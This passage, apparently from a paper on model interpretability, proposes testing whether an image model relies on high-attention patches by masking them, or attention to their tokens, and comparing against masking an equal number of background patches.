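A more direct test would hide only the patches that are bright in the attention map and compare the effect with that of hiding the same number of ordinary background patches. Changing the pixels would show whether the model depends on that part of the picture, and masking attention to the patches' tokens would show whether it depends on those tokens.
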